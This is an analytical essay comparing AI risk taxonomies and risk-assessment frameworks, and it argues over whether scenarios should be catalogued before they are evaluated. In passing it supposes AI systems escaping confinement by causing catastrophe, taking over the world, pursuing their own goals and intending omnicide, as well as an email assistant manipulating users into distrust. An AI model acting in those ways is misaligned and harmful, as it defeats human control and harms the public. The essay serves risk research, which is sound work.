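# Taxonomies of AI Risk Scenarios and Whether Listing Should Come Before Judging

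## Scenarios, taxonomies and the steps of a risk assessment

A taxonomy of AI risk scenarios is a sorted list of ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm. Researchers and public bodies have published dozens, with entries ranging from biased credit decisions to human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, groups risks under three headings: malicious use (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, loss of control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on human autonomy). A list like this can omit how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and what people should do about it.

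Many compilers leave those questions open on purpose. The listing-first thesis is the claim that people should catalogue scenarios before evaluating them. Its critics reply that nobody can describe a risk without already judging it, and that listing a scenario makes it look more credible than it is. Some, but not all, of this disagreement comes from loose terminology. Risk analysts have had fairly exact terms since the early 1980s.

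### Hazards, scenarios and lists

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes this definition from existing standards, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, uses it too. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes hazard from risk with the example of an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it, but the risk is much smaller on the liner Queen Elizabeth than in a rowboat. The liner is a safeguard, and safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

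In AI, the hazard is usually something a model can do. Chin counts a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a hazard because they can serve medical research or a weapons project. According to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring such capabilities. They regard a capability score as an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that people writing about AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, so a published "list of risks" may well include hazards.

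A scenario describes a course of events that leads from a starting condition to a harm. Chin's simplest version has three parts: a hazard (a model with weapons capabilities), an event (someone releases a chemical or biological agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death).

A catalogue is a list of scenarios or risks, in any order. It becomes a taxonomy when someone sorts the entries into categories by a stated rule. The feature used to sort them, such as cause, intent or type of harm, is the principle of division. One catalogue can have more than one taxonomy. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes two in the AI Risk Repository, a large collection that Slattery and colleagues compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The causal taxonomy sorts risks by whether a human or an AI caused the harm,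 whether it was caused on purpose, and when. The other sorts them by domain, such as misinformation, privacy and discrimination.

Chin defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Every existential risk is therefore catastrophic, but not every catastrophic risk is existential. For example, an engineered pandemic could kill ten million people but leave the survivors able to recover.

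### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick were consultants who worked on nuclear safety, and they wanted a definition of risk that would hold up in courtrooms and public hearings. Their proposal was that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer fills one slot of a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

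*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Here *sᵢ* is a description of a scenario, *pᵢ* is its probability and *xᵢ* is a measure of the damage it does.

Chin's weapons case can be written in this form, with purely illustrative figures. Here *s* is the story, in which a small group without specialist training gets step-by-step help from an AI model, grows a pathogen and releases it in a city. The probability that this happens within five years is *p*, say 1 in 2,000, and the damage is *x*, say 10,000 deaths.

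Kaplan and Garrick advised against multiplying the last two numbers and calling the product the risk. Here the product would be five expected deaths, the same score as a scenario that was certain to kill five people, although the two are plainly different. They preferred to rank the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst one downwards. The resulting curve gives, for any level of damage, the probability of at least that much. In the fuller version of their definition, the analyst is also uncertain how often each scenario would occur and puts a probability distribution over that frequency, which turns the single curve into a family of curves.

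The scenario slot has to be filled first, because the other two hold the scenario's probability and its damage, and neither can be defined until somebody has written down what the scenario is. The description can be very coarse. A forecaster who gives a probability for "human extinction caused by AI before 2100" has filled the *s* slot without tracing any path to extinction. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that what they called scenarios are really categories of scenarios, and that "pipe break" in a reactor study covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage.

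So whoever lists the scenarios also decides where one category ends and the next begins. Kaplan and Garrick required the categories to be mutually exclusive, so that no event falls into two of them. AI risk catalogues often don't meet this requirement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that many entries in the MIT repository overlap. This does little harm in a reference work, but anyone who assigns a probability to each entry and adds them up will count the overlaps twice.

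Scenarios alone are not a risk assessment either. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios cannot support real decisions about trade-offs without estimates, and that estimates alone cannot give a comprehensive picture. According to Jackson and colleagues, work on catastrophic AI risk now leans heavily toward scenarios, which have become sophisticated, while methods for assigning them probabilities remain scarce.

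### The entry for what nobody has thought of

Kaplan and Garrick responded to a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents. Critics had argued that the possible scenarios are infinite and any list is finite, so the analysts' care with the listed scenarios was no reassurance about the missing ones. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about lists but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete in the same way.

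Their remedy was to add one more category, *s*ₙ₊₁, for every scenario that the *n* named ones leave out. This catch-all category makes the set logically complete. It is still standard teaching, and TU Delft's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* presents it as the usual answer to an endless supply of possible scenarios.

Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that analysts always have one piece of evidence about the probability of a category whose contents are unknown. Nothing in the category has happened yet, or the analysts would have moved it onto the named list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, applies to this record as it does to any other evidence. If unlisted accidents arrive at a constant rate of *f* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e*^(−*fT*). At a rate of one per hundred years, the chance of a thousand reactor-years without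 such an accident would be about 1 in 22,000, so a record of that length is strong evidence for a lower rate. Ten years without one would be unremarkable, with a chance of about 90 per cent.

The record for advanced AI is short, and the assumption of a constant rate is hard to defend when the systems change every few months. A clean record is also evidence only about how often unlisted scenarios occur, not about how much damage they would do, so the value of *x* for the catch-all category remains close to a guess.

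*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most capable AI systems, is more pessimistic than Kaplan and Garrick were. It argues that many of the potential harms have neither occurred nor been seriously imagined, and that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can enumerate the outcomes. In practice, most analysts model a few scenarios and leave out the rest. Jackson and colleagues convened a workshop of 22 experts, where this omission led to the suggestion that many current methods yield only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound is good enough for comparing two safety measures but is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

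### Identification, analysis, evaluation

The triplets define what a risk assessment should contain. The usual reference for the order of work is *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization, better known as ISO 31000. It divides risk assessment into three steps.

Risk identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. Risk analysis means working out their nature and, where appropriate, their level, including the likelihood of events and the size of their consequences. Risk evaluation means comparing the results of the analysis with "risk criteria" to see where the organisation needs to act. It may decide to do nothing further, consider ways of treating the risk, keep existing controls, analyse more, or reconsider its objectives. Identification supplies the *s* in the triplets, and analysis supplies *p* and *x*. Evaluation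 adds the comparison with criteria, which the triplets do not contain.

The organisation should set its risk criteria at the start of the assessment, and the criteria should reflect its values, so even in this orderly scheme some value judgements come before any listing. ISO also notes that people often present the process as sequential, although it is iterative in practice.

The guidelines define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessing. Touzet and colleagues consider this less suitable for advanced AI, whose dangers extend to society at large. They prefer the definition in another ISO document, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The guidelines are also due to change, as ISO's entry for the third edition of *Risk management* shows a committee draft under review. Still, putting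 identification first is widespread. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists identification first among its four components of risk management, ahead of analysis, mitigation and governance.

### Two meanings of "evaluation"

In ISO 31000, "evaluation" means comparing finished estimates with criteria. Irigoyen and colleagues divide AI risk assessment into identification and analysis, and say the analyst "evaluates" likelihood and severity during analysis. These are different tasks, so it helps to give them different names.

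A likelihood judgement is about how probable a scenario is. A value judgement is about how bad an outcome is, whether a risk is acceptable, or what should be done.

Suppose two officials disagree about whether a company should release the AI model in the pathogen example. If one puts the probability of an attack at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000, better evidence could in principle resolve their disagreement. If both accept 1 in 2,000 but disagree about whether the model's benefits to medicine justify that risk, no further study of pathogens will settle the matter. Kaplan and Garrick made the related argument that no risk is acceptable in isolation. In their view, people accept a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and only if they cannot get the same benefits more safely.

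The damage term, *x*, involves both facts and values. The number of people a scenario would kill is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer, but how bad those deaths are compared with, say, the collapse of a country's courts is a value judgment. Kaplan and Garrick let *x* be a list of separate quantities, such as lives and property, for such cases. Anyone who wants to combine them into a single number has to weigh them against each other.

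Published figures often mix the two kinds of judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports ratings of 24 risks by 272 experts, who gave probability distributions over a severity scale with a five-year horizon. The averages are reported as "expected severity", and dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks were among the highest. This score depends both on how likely the experts think each level of harm is and on how the scale ranks one harm against another, so two risks can have the same score for different reasons.

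"List now, evaluate later" is therefore ambiguous. A person who says it may want to put off assigning probabilities, assigning values, or both.

### Three versions of the listing-first thesis

The thesis is ambiguous in another way too, because "first" can refer to time, to logic or to a division of labour.

The temporal version requires the list to be finished before anyone starts judging what is on it. The expert survey of 24 risks fits this pattern because it took its risks from the catalogue that Slattery and colleagues had already compiled.

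According to the logical version, a scenario must be described before anyone can judge how probable or how bad it is. This is the dependence among Kaplan and Garrick's slots. It doesn't require the list to be finished before judging begins, so an analyst who describes one scenario, judges it, and moves on to the next follows the logical version but not the temporal one.

In the institutional version, different people should do the listing and the judging. Touzet and colleagues sketch one such arrangement for AI, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits that society has set in advance. The developers estimate likelihoods as well as describing scenarios, but others decide how much risk to tolerate, which is a value judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar division. Its experts synthesise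 scientific evidence and make no specific policy recommendations, according to the page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

A person can accept any one of these versions without the others. A single analyst who lists scenarios in January and judges them in March follows the temporal version but not the institutional one. If one team adds scenarios while a separate team rates them, they follow the institutional version but not the temporal one.

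## How AI risk taxonomies divide the field

Turning a catalogue of AI risk scenarios into a taxonomy requires choosing how to divide them, and AI researchers have made very different choices. Some sort scenarios by what causes the harm or who is accountable for it, others by the type of harm or how quickly it arrives. Scenarios grouped together in one taxonomy may therefore be far apart in another, and some that fit clearly in one may not fit in another at all.

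### Causes and stages

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classifies eight ways an AI system could become dangerous, by timing and cause. The system can become dangerous before or after deployment, and the cause can be someone's deliberate act, someone's mistake, the system's surroundings, or the system modifying itself.

An insider who sabotages a system during development belongs in the "on purpose" column, in the row before deployment. A hacker who later reverses a sign in the system's objective, so that it tries to maximise cancer cases, belongs in the same column, in the row after deployment. Misheard voice commands are mistakes after deployment. The column for surroundings includes an AI program that arrives in a radio signal from space and a cosmic ray that flips the one bit of memory that a system's friendliness depends on.

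The grid shows when each danger arises, which matters because a test before release cannot catch a later hack. Having cells to fill may also lead people to consider causes they would not have thought of first, such as cosmic rays. Yampolskiy concedes that cosmic rays are very unlikely to make an AI dangerous and includes them because the probability isn't zero. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes the matrix as an attempt to cover all paths to dangerous systems, whatever their likelihood or severity. That is true of the cells, but Yampolskiy judges freely in the surrounding text. He calls deliberately malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, thinks a film-style robot revolt is probably the least likely path, and rates technological unemployment as a mild danger.

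The categories also overlap. Yampolskiy says that most of the problems would fit several categories and that he put each where it was most likely to occur. The distinction between "before" and "after" is unclear for a system that keeps improving itself. The grid also describes only one system at a time. Yampolskiy mentions that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe, but he has to classify this under changes that originate in the system itself, which fits poorly because no single system has the problem.

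*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses nearly the same four causes as Yampolskiy's grid but drops the timing. Its sources of catastrophe are malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). In Yampolskiy's grid, the environment meant cosmic rays and alien signals. Here it means competition, which pushes armies to automate their weapons and companies to automate their workers' jobs until everybody depends on AI systems. Accidents here come from the kind of organization that produced Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster, rather than from bugs in the code.

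Hendrycks and his co-authors picked these four sources because they think each warrants intervention, and they wrote for a wide audience. For each category, they give stories, policy proposals and a description of how things would look if people managed the risk well. They thus address what ought to be done but postpone the question of likelihood, remarking only that some of their catastrophes are more probable than others and that some rule each other out.

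Sorting by source works badly when a scenario has several sources. Suppose a company racing its competitors neglects security, a thief copies its model, and a terrorist group uses the copy. The race, an organizational failure and malicious use all contributed, so the scenario could be filed under any of the three. Hendrycks and colleagues put theft by malicious actors under organizational risks. They put the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, although the agents would then do the damage on their own.

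*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) uses a much larger grid. Its eight rows follow the AI's level of capability, from narrow AI (good at one thing) through young AI (slightly above human level, improving itself and fighting for its survival) to mature AI that has taken over the Earth or more. Its ten columns follow agency, starting with human error, human terrorism and humans who gamble for profit, then covering several kinds of misaligned AI and interactions among many agents, and ending with catastrophes that happen because there was no AI to prevent them. People can use the level to judge how much time they have to prepare and the agency to identify whom they should try to stop.

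Turchin and Denkenberger claim that their classification allowed them to identify new risks. They name bioterrorists with narrow AI, the threats from young AI, and "AI halting", in which an AI that already runs the world stops working because of a technical fault or a philosophical impasse. A grid could help with this because whoever fills it in has to consider what the AI in each row would do. For an AI that is cleverer than its makers but still locked up, the table lists causing a catastrophe in order to escape.

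However, the only evidence for the claim is two researchers' account of their own work, and a plain brainstorm might have produced the same items. Their summary also calls the scenarios "new or underexplored", which is a weaker claim, because an underexplored risk is one that somebody had already described. They are more convincing about what they call orphaned risks, which earlier writers mentioned and later ones dropped because the topic was unfashionable or belonged to a rival group. A grid has categories where these risks can be listed again.

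Turchin and Denkenberger's table also doesn't reliably show which risks have been overlooked. Well over half of its eighty cells are blank, and a blank may mean that the combination is impossible or that nobody has thought of an example. Some omissions are deliberate, because they left out items that might give terrorists ideas. The rows are also based on the assumption that AI grows steadily until one system improves itself past all the others. If several systems stay roughly equal for decades, most of the lower rows describe stages that never happen.

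### Accountability, question by question

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted a taxonomy that could not leave anything out. They borrowed the idea from fault tree analysis, in which an engineer starts from the failure to be avoided and splits the possibilities at every branch so that nothing falls between them. Their starting point is any harm from AI on the scale of a whole society, and their principle of division is accountability. The tree has five questions:

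1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is a case of "diffusion of responsibility". In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took over a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes.
2. If there is such a group, did it expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected". A company might generate hate speech to train a filter and then accidentally leak the collection.
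3. If it expected a major impact, did it also expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is "worse than expected", as when an email assistant gets more approval by making its users anxious and gradually teaches millions of people to distrust each other.
4. If it foresaw the risk, did it intend to harm anyone? If not, this is "willful indifference". A firm that ignores its own employees' warnings about a profitable product belongs here.
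5. If it did intend harm, was it acting for a state? If not, this is "criminal weaponization", and if so, "state weaponization".

Five yes-or-no questions in a row lead to six possible endpoints, and every harm must reach one of them if each question has an answer, so the claim to be exhaustive is correct in this sense. But exhaustiveness is easy to achieve, as Critch and Russell themselves point out. For example, sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month is just as exhaustive but not useful.

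Some of the questions don't have a clear answer, though, because "unified", "primarily", "major" and "substantial" are matters of degree. If a company publishes a model and thousands of volunteers modify it, there may or may not be one accountable group. If the engineers foresaw a disaster and the directors didn't believe them, it is hard to say what "the creators" expected. Critch and Russell are unsure about a real case, the Microsoft chatbot Tay, which they would count as "worse than expected" or perhaps as criminal weaponization. Tay still has a place in the tree, but two people could place it differently without either being wrong.

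A harder problem is that the questions are about a technology's creators, while many harms come from its users. One of the examples of criminal weaponization in *TASRA* is a program for delivery drones that somebody repurposes to carry explosives. Because the drones' makers wanted to deliver parcels, anyone who follows the questions literally will leave the tree at "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected", before reaching the question about criminals. The example works only if the person who modifies the program counts as its creator. That is a sensible reading, but the tree has no rule for it. The labels can also mislead. A private company that lawfully sold armed robots to security guards would end up under criminal weaponization.

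Critch and Russell's last four questions are about one group's expectations and intentions, and "diffusion of responsibility" covers scenarios with no such group behind them. They call this category a hedge in case the other five are not exhaustive. It serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all category, but its description tells people what kind of scenario to look for. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, a "production web" of fully automated companies trades mostly with itself, outcompetes every firm that still employs people, and finally uses up the water and farmland that humans need, without anyone having planned it.

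They criticise Yampolskiy's grid because it cannot classify this, as it is based on the assumption that each system has a single intention behind it. The criticism is fair for the purpose and mistake columns but less fair for the surroundings column, which Yampolskiy defined loosely enough ("miscellaneous cases") to cover almost anything.

The guarantee, then, covers categories and not scenarios. A person could accept every branch of the tree and never think of a flash crash.

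In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) apply the same method to a narrower subject, scenarios in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. Their five categories are, in order, unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by states, institutions, individuals or an AI. They call these categories exhaustive, and they prevent overlap by putting each scenario into the earliest category it fits. If a state orders a massacre and its AI systems then decide to kill the survivors, the case counts as omnicide by states. Because the AI category comes last, it includes only scenarios that fit none of the others, so a tally by category would understate how often an AI's own intentions were involved.

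Unlike most compilers, Critch and Tsimerman say they aim to persuade. People who hear that AI might cause extinction tend to ask "But how?", so they answer with a story for each category, hoping to build support for preventive measures. This aim explains much of what they include and leave out. They give one vivid story per category and don't try to cover the range of stories that would fit. They offer no solutions, which they treat as a political matter, and say almost nothing about the benefits of AI, which they leave to the companies' advertisements. They also omit extinction through falling birth rates as arguably less urgent, and apologize in case this is a moral failing.

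The paper gives no probabilities either, and it says that none of these futures is inevitable. But it aims to convince readers that omnicide is plausible, which is a vague judgement of likelihood that its authors had made before they wrote the list.

### Taxonomies compiled from the literature

Other researchers collect risks first and look for categories afterwards. In *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) did this for the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The team, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, held workshops to think of risks, then searched research papers, policy documents, civil society reports and the news for any they had missed. They ended up with 21 risks, which they grouped by theme into six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses;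 harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

Searching cannshow that such a list is complete. Weidinger and colleagues call their taxonomy comprehensive but expect to add further risks to it. A longer first version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), is more open about this limit. It describes itself as a snapshot, begun in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, and warns that some risks become visible only with time. Critch and Russell's tree does not become outdated in this way, because its yes-or-no questions will also sort harms that appear later.

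The compiled list, however, gives developers more to act on. Most of its 21 risks come with a mechanism, evidence and possible remedies, whereas an endpoint of the tree is only a heading until somebody thinks of an example. Under discrimination, for instance, Weidinger and colleagues cite a test in which the language model GPT-3 completed an analogy by linking "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases.

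Sorting by type of harm shows who gets hurt and how, but it is less good at showing who is responsible. The six areas are also not purely types of harm, since "malicious uses" is defined by intent. False medical advice that a chatbot gives by accident is a misinformation harm, but the same advice written at a swindler's request counts as a malicious use, even though the effect on the patient is the same. Sorting by harm also leaves out the setting. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) praises taxonomies of this kind as maps but finds them too broad for assessing individual risks, since false statements may be dangerous when a user wants political information and harmless when the user wants a short story.

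Weidinger and colleagues also use likelihood to decide what to list. They separate "observed" risks from "anticipated" ones and include an anticipated risk only if they consider it likely enough to merit attention. They set aside superintelligence, harms that depend on particular applications, and harms from training the models, such as the working conditions of the people who label the data. These limits are reasonable for a paper about existing language models, and the paper states them openly. But anyone who copies the six headings without the scope section will have a list that appears to cover AI risk in general.

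The MIT repository is one step further removed from the original scenarios, because its sources include both the accountability tree and the taxonomies of Weidinger and colleagues (*The AI risk repository*, 2024).

### Speed, and several dimensions at once

Weidinger and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for superintelligence, and writers on extinction have often treated biased or intrusive AI as a separate and lesser subject. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that these lesser harms can also contribute to an existential catastrophe. She divides existential risks by how the catastrophe is caused. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes it in one abrupt, large-scale event. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

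Kasirzadeh reaches the accumulative hypothesis through systems analysis, which studies how a small disturbance can spread through a network, be amplified by feedback, and change the state of the whole system once it passes a threshold. She applies this to the economy, politics and the military. Her illustration is an imagined 2040 in which fabricated video has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation by itself. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

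Kasirzadeh's division shows that these troubles make each other worse, whereas a list sorted by type of harm would only give each a separate entry. She relies on a thought experiment, which can show that such a collapse is conceivable but not that it is likely, and she leaves open how anyone would locate the threshold. Both of her hypotheses end abruptly, the decisive one with a single event and the accumulative one with a trigger and a collapse. They therefore leave out a gradual loss of human influence without any collapse, which could be just as permanent.

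Chin reviewed the existing overviews of catastrophic risk, found their categories fairly subjective, and tried describing each risk along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want
- entity: whether the harm comes from humans, AIs or both
- polarity: one agent or several
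- linearity: a direct causal chain, or one with feedback and cascades
- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved in the activity or spills over to others
- order: a direct effect, or an effect of an effect

Six of these dimensions have two values and one has three, which makes 192 possible profiles. Chin fills in the profiles of six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He chose these risks because people often discuss them, so the list is not systematic, although the dimensions are.

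A profile shows resemblances that a single heading would hide. Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks differ on only one dimension, because a cyberattack might not need a human attacker. Both are intentional, so checks on who is using a model could help against both. But a profile doesn't show the order of events, and two risks with the same profile can unfold quite differently, so Chin adds a pathway from hazard to harm for each risk. In gradual loss of control, the hazard is an AI with general capabilities, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose their autonomy. Since most people want capable AI, Chin concludes that safeguards have to come late in this pathway, in how society absorbs the technology and provides for the people it displaces.

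More dimensions also give people more chances to disagree about how to classify a risk. Chin codes the reach of a biological attack as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those involved in the activity, though nearly all the victims would be bystanders. For gradual loss of control, Chin codes competency and order as variable in the main text but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. That is a discrepancy on two of seven dimensions by a single author, and separate teams would probably differ more. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and assigns no probabilities or severities.

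### One scenario in four schemes

In a hypothetical scenario, companies spend fifteen years letting AI systems set their prices, choose their suppliers, approve loans and finally decide where to invest. Each step saves money, and firms that hold back lose customers. The systems come from dozens of vendors and work as advertised. By the end, most people have lost their jobs and live on government payments. No government can overrule the systems without causing shortages, and what people want has little effect on what the economy produces.

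This is one scenario, with one set of events. Four of the schemes classify it as follows.

| Scheme | Name for the scenario | What decides the placement | Examples nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Socioeconomic harm | People lose work and income | The energy use of language models, damage to creative professions |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Competition forces each firm to hand over control | Autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare |
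| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group created the technology | The flash crash of 2010 |
| Chin | Gradual loss of control | Nobody intends it, many agents interact, and the effects feed on each other | Biological weapons, sudden AI takeover |

None of these placements is wrong, but some fit better than others. The socioeconomic harm heading covers the lost jobs but not the loss of control, which is arguably the worst part. "AI race" explains why the firms kept going but leaves out what happened to everyone else. Chin's category is unsurprisingly the closest fit, since he based its pathway on a published scenario in which AI gradually takes over the economy.

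Small changes to the story show which facts affect each scheme's classification. Suppose a single company had supplied all the systems, expecting great benefits and no serious danger. Critch and Russell would then move the scenario to "worse than expected", because one accountable group would have misjudged the risk. The people living on government payments would notice no difference, and Weidinger and colleagues would classify the scenario as before. In Chin's scheme, one dimension might switch from several agents to one. Now suppose that a state monopoly had made the transfer, with no competitors at home or abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues could no longer attribute the scenario to an AI race, and they would have no other obvious place for it, since nobody acted maliciously, no organisation had an accident and no AI went rogue.

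The four names also suggest different responses. An official who reads "socioeconomic harm" will think of retraining and unemployment benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Critch and Russell want an institution that monitors how the world's algorithms interact and checks whether humanity could still shut them down. Each proposal addresses a real part of the scenario, but an official with only one of the taxonomies might never hear of the other two. An official who merged all four would have four entries for the same course of events, with hardly any shared wording to show that they were duplicates.

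## The case for cataloguing before judging

Duplicate entries across taxonomies are a good reason to sort out the lists before anyone argues about their contents. The general argument for working in that order has four premises:

1. Work on AI risk is so scattered that nobody knows the full range of risks people have described.
2. Nobody can assess a risk that nobody has listed.
3. People who judge risks early stop looking for others too soon.
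4. People who disagree about likelihood or values can still agree on a list.

Together they are meant to support the listing-first thesis. They need separate tests, because they depend on different kinds of evidence.

### How scattered the lists are

The MIT repository is a large-scale attempt to catalogue AI risks. Its compilers searched for documents that classify AI risks and copied out the risks in them, keeping to the original wording. The March 2026 version of *The AI risk repository* describes this method.

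In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for English-language work that combined AI with words such as "taxonomy" and "hazard". References, citations and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers then screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from each decision to keep or reject a record and moves the most promising ones to the front of the queue. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row, and they stopped with 9,343 records unread. They nearly missed one of four papers that the team already considered essential, because the program had put it several thousand places down the queue. They reached it only after they switched to a different model.

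The MIT AI Risk Repository team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The database search had found 21 of these, and the other 22 came from reference lists, citations and experts. By December 2025 the team had received another 122 suggestions, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. The database search had therefore found fewer than a third of the documents. Some of the later additions did not exist in April 2024, but others did. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 additions included a discussion paper that the British government had published in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit. If a team that collects such documents systematically took until the end of 2025 to add this one, a civil servant with only an afternoon to search has little chance of finding everything.

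The 74 documents contain 1,725 risks. The team sorted them using best-fit framework synthesis. They started with an existing taxonomy, revised its categories to accommodate risks that didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing. They did this twice, once for causes and once for harms, because documents that classify risks by one rarely go into the other.

For the causal taxonomy they started from Yampolskiy's grid and arrived, after three rounds, at questions about cause, intent and timing, each with an "other" option for unclear cases. For the domain taxonomy they started from the six areas of Weidinger and colleagues and ended up with seven domains and 24 subdomains:

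| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
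| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The team could place 1,480 of the risks in the causal taxonomy and 1,506 in the domain taxonomy. Much of the remainder was too vague or wasn't a risk. For example, one source listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation would cause harm. A single team member coded each risk, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. The team also concedes that starting from an existing taxonomy gives the result a particular "lens". A synthesis that began with Critch and Russell's accountability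 tree would probably have produced quite different headings.

The team used the subdomains to measure how much of the field each document covers. The average is 8 of the 24, with a range of 1 to 20, so a person who relied on one typical framework would encounter about a third of the subdomains. More than three quarters of the documents discuss failures of AI systems. Only 7 per cent mention multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, and only 3 per cent (two documents) mention the welfare of AI systems.

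These figures are good evidence that the lists are scattered, but they exaggerate the gaps somewhat. Any single list looks incomplete next to the combined contents of 74, and a framework for chatbots doesn't need to cover the mining of metals for computer chips. The team also excluded documents about only one kind of risk. A 200-page report on multi-agent risks would not have counted, so the 7 per cent reflects how often general frameworks mention the subject and is weak evidence of how much people have written about it.

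The lists are scattered, and their inconsistent terms make the problem worse. Psychologists call using one name for different things a "jingle" fallacy, and using different names for one thing a "jangle" fallacy. The team's example of a jingle is "privacy," which some documents use when a model leaks sensitive information from its training data and others use to mean freedom from government surveillance. Anyone comparing two such documents by their headings would wrongly conclude that they agree. A company might deal with the leak by cleaning its data, but that would not stop government surveillance. The repository separates the two meanings, with leaks under "privacy and security" and surveillance under "malicious actors." The automated economy is an example of a jangle, because some call it "gradual loss of control" and others "diffusion of responsibility."

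### Assessing what nobody has listed

Almost by definition, nobody can assess an unlisted risk, as Kaplan and Garrick's triplets show. But a description in the analyst's own notebook is enough. The analyst doesn't need a public catalogue, let alone a complete one, and can leave unnamed risks to the catch-all category. Taken strictly, then, the premise supports only the logical version of the listing-first thesis.

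A looser reading is more useful. Organisations often work from checklists, and people using a checklist tend to consider what is on it. The MIT team encourages companies to use the 24 subdomains this way in design reviews and suggests that auditors build their protocols around the seven domains. A company using an average framework instead would get no prompt to consider 16 of the subdomains. A survey of documents cannot establish whether its staff would overlook them.

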